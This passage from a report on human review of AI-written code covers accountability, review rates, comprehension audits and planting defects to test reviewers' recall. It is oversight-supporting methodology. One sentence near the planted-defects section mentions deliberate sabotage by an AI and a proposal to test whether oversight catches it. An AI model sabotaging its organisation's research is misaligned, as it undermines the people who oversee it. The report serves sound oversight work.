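A less obvious purpose of human approval is to share responsibility. Alami, Jensen and Ernst studied this in *Accountability in code review* (2025), using 16 interviews and focus groups with simulated reviews. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that peer review can turn an author's individual responsibility into a collective one, and that replacing the human reviewer with an AI disrupts this because the obligation is no longer mutual. A colleague who approves a change takes on some of the responsibility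 for it and will want the same care in return, whereas an AI does neither.

*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) also reports that engineers felt answerable to their team when peers reviewed their code, and to their own professional standards when an AI did. This may change little for a conscientious author, but a careless one no longer has to answer to a colleague.

These findings describe how small groups of people felt, and they don't show that the code got worse. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This suggests that responsibility can affect how carefully people check, as well as who gets blamed later.

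When an AI reviews code first, the author and the human reviewer can both blame the AI. An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues explained that a reviewer can tell an author "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me", while the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote it that way. This makes criticism easier to take, but it also means a problem can pass between them without either taking responsibility for it.

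Practitioners' accounts suggest that none of this follows automatically from using AI. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 web articles and Reddit discussions and used an AI model to label the claims in them. They used these labels to build a causal model with 26 factors and 67 links between them. The model's main proposition is that review determines whether coding agents help or harm a team's software, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review.

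Even many opinions can't establish that. The sources include vendors and enthusiastic early adopters, and an AI may have written some of the articles. So Agarwal and colleagues offer the model as a theory for others to test.

### How often a person reviews AI-written changes

Agarwal and colleagues built the theory because they were unsure how to interpret their own GitHub data. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author, and OWASP's rule is ambiguous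 on the same point.

The larger analysis by Bodkin and colleagues counts only reviews by someone other than the author. It covers 224 organisations that develop AI publicly on GitHub, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The researchers compared early 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026.

About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use got a human review, nearly the same as in early 2024. The monthly rate for those with detected AI use was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This comparison counts every pull request equally, which gives busy repositories the most influence. Weighting repositories by their number of active contributors instead made the gap disappear. A few busy repositories that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review could produce this pattern, even if most teams treat both kinds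 of code alike.

Review was much rarer for "fleet operators", which the study defines as accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter. The review rate for these 42 accounts was around 50% in early 2024 and fell below 30% in 2026. It fell less, to a median of 40%, among repositories that were active throughout. Because the definition uses volume alone, the group may not consist only of developers who run fleets of AI agents. Some of the accounts may submit routine updates by fixed rules, and such updates need little review.

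By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention, but the median regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as many lines. Reviewers were therefore probably writing at least as many comments as before (2.8 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 and 2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3), spread over far more code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different groups of pull requests.

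Many tools leave no trace, so the "non-AI" group certainly contains some AI-written code, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller. More importantly, a recorded review shows only that somebody pressed a button, not that they read or understood the change.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with an oral exam, which they call a "comprehension audit." They designed it for the leading AI companies, where AI writes most new code and may soon do most of the research. An independent expert first studies a finished piece of work without telling the people responsible for it. These people then attend a meeting of about 90 minutes, with too little notice to cram for it, and have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, and how it can fail.

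The team may use tools to find and display code but not to produce answers. At least one responsible person must be able to explain each important part, but nobody has to know everything. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can explain the parts it couldn't. A failure must not affect anyone's performance review, because that would encourage cheating and scapegoating.

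One of the paper's invented examples shows what the meeting adds to ordinary records. A team has built a system that compares experimental AI models and passes on the best one. Its tests pass and a person has reviewed every pull request. The auditor asks what happens when an experiment stops early, and the team lead answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished one could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

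No AI company has tried the audits yet. The researchers estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, which is far too much for an online shop. A shop could run a smaller version in which someone picks a merged change at random once a week and asks its approver to explain it for ten minutes, with the code on the screen and the AI switched off. For the discount-code fix, a good question would be what happens to a customer in California on the evening of 31 March.

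A few such conversations are enough to find a widespread problem. If approvers can't explain a quarter of the changes, nine random picks will all miss the problem about 8% of the time (0.75⁹). If they can't explain 5%, it takes 45 picks to have a 90% chance of finding a change they can't explain. The conversations are a limited test, because a person can understand a change well and still overlook a bug in it.

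### Signs of rubber-stamping and their innocent explanations

Asking reviewers how strict they are is no substitute for testing what they approve. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests, and 43.9% said they would withhold approval while they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for human-written ones. But the same paper cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no clear difference, and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

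Teams therefore tend to look in their review platform's records for signs that approval isn't real, but each of the usual signs also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves without a comment | They may not have read the change | The change was good, the author had already fixed the AI's findings, or the two people talked in person |
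| The reviewer spends very little time per line | Nobody can read 400 lines of new logic in a minute | A tool generated most of the lines, the reviewer helped to design the change, or they read it in their own editor, where the platform doesn't measure time |
| The reviewer nearly always agrees with the AI | They may be copying its verdict | The AI is usually right |
| Users find defects after the merge | The reviewer should have caught them | Careful reviewers miss many defects too, and some depend on facts that nobody knew at the time |

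A reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI is especially hard to interpret. Suppose the AI judges 200 changes ready to merge and 10 of them contain a serious defect. A careful reviewer who finds five of these defects and has no other objections agrees with the AI in 97.5% of cases, while a reviewer who reads nothing and approves everything agrees in 100%. A manager could not reliably tell the two reviewers apart by their agreement rates.

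Defects found later are closer to what the team cares about, but they are few and slow to appear. In the same example, the careful reviewer lets 5 defects through and the careless one lets through 10. If a fifth of them are found within three months, the team sees one from the careful reviewer and two from the careless one.

The signs are more useful in combination. If a reviewer approves 300 lines of new payment code within 40 seconds and without a comment, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation, and the team should ask about it. But good figures don't prove that the review was good, as the failed audit shows. Reviewers who know that their manager counts comments can also easily improve their figures without reviewing more carefully, for example by suggesting a clearer variable name on every change.

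### Planting defects the AI misses

A team can measure what share of defects its human reviewers catch only if it knows how many defects there were. It can plant a known number of defects for this purpose. These should be defects that the AI reviewer misses, because the team depends on humans to catch those.

1. **Choose the defects.** The team takes bugs from its own history and recreates similar ones in current changes. It runs the AI reviewer on each altered change three times and keeps only the defects that the AI misses every time.
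2. **Divide the reviewers at random.** Half of them see the AI's comments when they open the change, and half don't. Each defect appears in both groups, so that neither group gets the harder ones. Both groups see the same version of the code.
3. **Decide beforehand what counts as finding a defect.** For the shop's time-zone problem, the question "Whose midnight is this?" would count, and "Please double-check the dates" wouldn't. The person who scores the reviews shouldn't know which group each one came from.
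4. **Compare the two groups' recall.**

Recall in the group with comments is *h′*, the share of the defects missed by the AI that the human catches. The GPT-4 experiment gave only an indirect estimate of it. Recall in the group without comments is the share of those defects that similar reviewers find alone. If recall is 50% without the comments and 30% with them, the comments are drawing attention away from other problems, and the team should consider hiding them until the reviewer has finished. If it's 10% in both groups, approval is a weak check on these defects and hiding the comments won't help. The reviewers may have too little time or may not know the code.

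This tests only for accidental defects. For deliberate sabotage by an AI, Bodkin and colleagues point to a separate proposal, in which an organisation directs an AI to undermine the organisation's own research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage.

### How many planted defects the test needs

Chance alone will produce some difference between the groups, so the test needs enough defects to tell a real fall from luck. For two groups of equal size, an approximate formula for the number of defects in each group is:

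*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the recall without the AI's comments and *p*₂ the recall with them. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 50% to 30%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90

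The test therefore needs about 90 planted defects per group, or 180 in all. A defect counts each time a reviewer receives it, so the team doesn't have to invent 180 different ones.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, which holds only if each reviewer gets a single defect. Five results from one careful person provide less information than five from different people. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of defects per reviewer and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. With five defects per reviewer and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.4.

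| Recall falls from 50% to | Defects per group, one per reviewer | Defects per group, five per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 384 | 538 |
| 30% | 90 | 126 |
| 20% | 36 | 50 |
| 14% | 22 | 31 |

The last row is the drop suggested by the GPT-4 experiment, and even a small team could detect an effect that large. Eight reviewers who each get three defects with the AI's comments and three without, in random order, produce 24 results per group. Comparing each reviewer's results with and without the comments also cancels out some of the differences between careful and careless reviewers. The defects should be of different kinds, or people will start looking for the one they missed last time. Reusing the same defect with several reviewers raises the number of results needed, because an easy defect is easy for all of them.

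A test that finds "no significant difference" can still miss a large effect. If each group has 90 defects and recall is 50% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way, so the AI's comments could be lowering recall substantially. The team should report this range along with the result.

### Consent and removal

Secretly planting bugs in colleagues' work would damage the trust that review depends on. The team should tell reviewers that some changes over the next three months will contain planted defects, explain why, and let anyone decline without giving a reason. Managers should see only the combined results. As in a comprehension audit, reviewers have to know that a miss won't count against them, or they will focus on protecting their records.

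Reviewers who expect planted defects will probably read more carefully than usual. Measured recall is therefore likely to be higher than everyday recall, so a poor result is more convincing than a good one. A long test period with few defects narrows this gap. Telling reviewers about the test might also reduce the effect of the AI's comments, if it leads them to deliberately check code the AI didn't comment on.

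The most serious practical risk of testing reviewers with planted defects is that one reaches customers. The safest method uses copies of old changes in a separate repository that can't release anything, but reviewers will know it's an exercise. When a live change contains a planted defect, its author has to know about it. A coordinator keeps a list of all the planted defects and sets up a check that blocks the merge, whatever the reviewer or the AI decides.

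As soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, the coordinator reveals the defect, and the author removes it and runs the tests again. The reviewer then looks at the corrected lines and approves the real change. Defects that could expose data or move money belong only in the separate repository, because the harm from a mistake in the procedure would outweigh anything learned from the test. At the end, the coordinator searches the shared codebase for every defect on the list, including any that an author may have copied into another branch.
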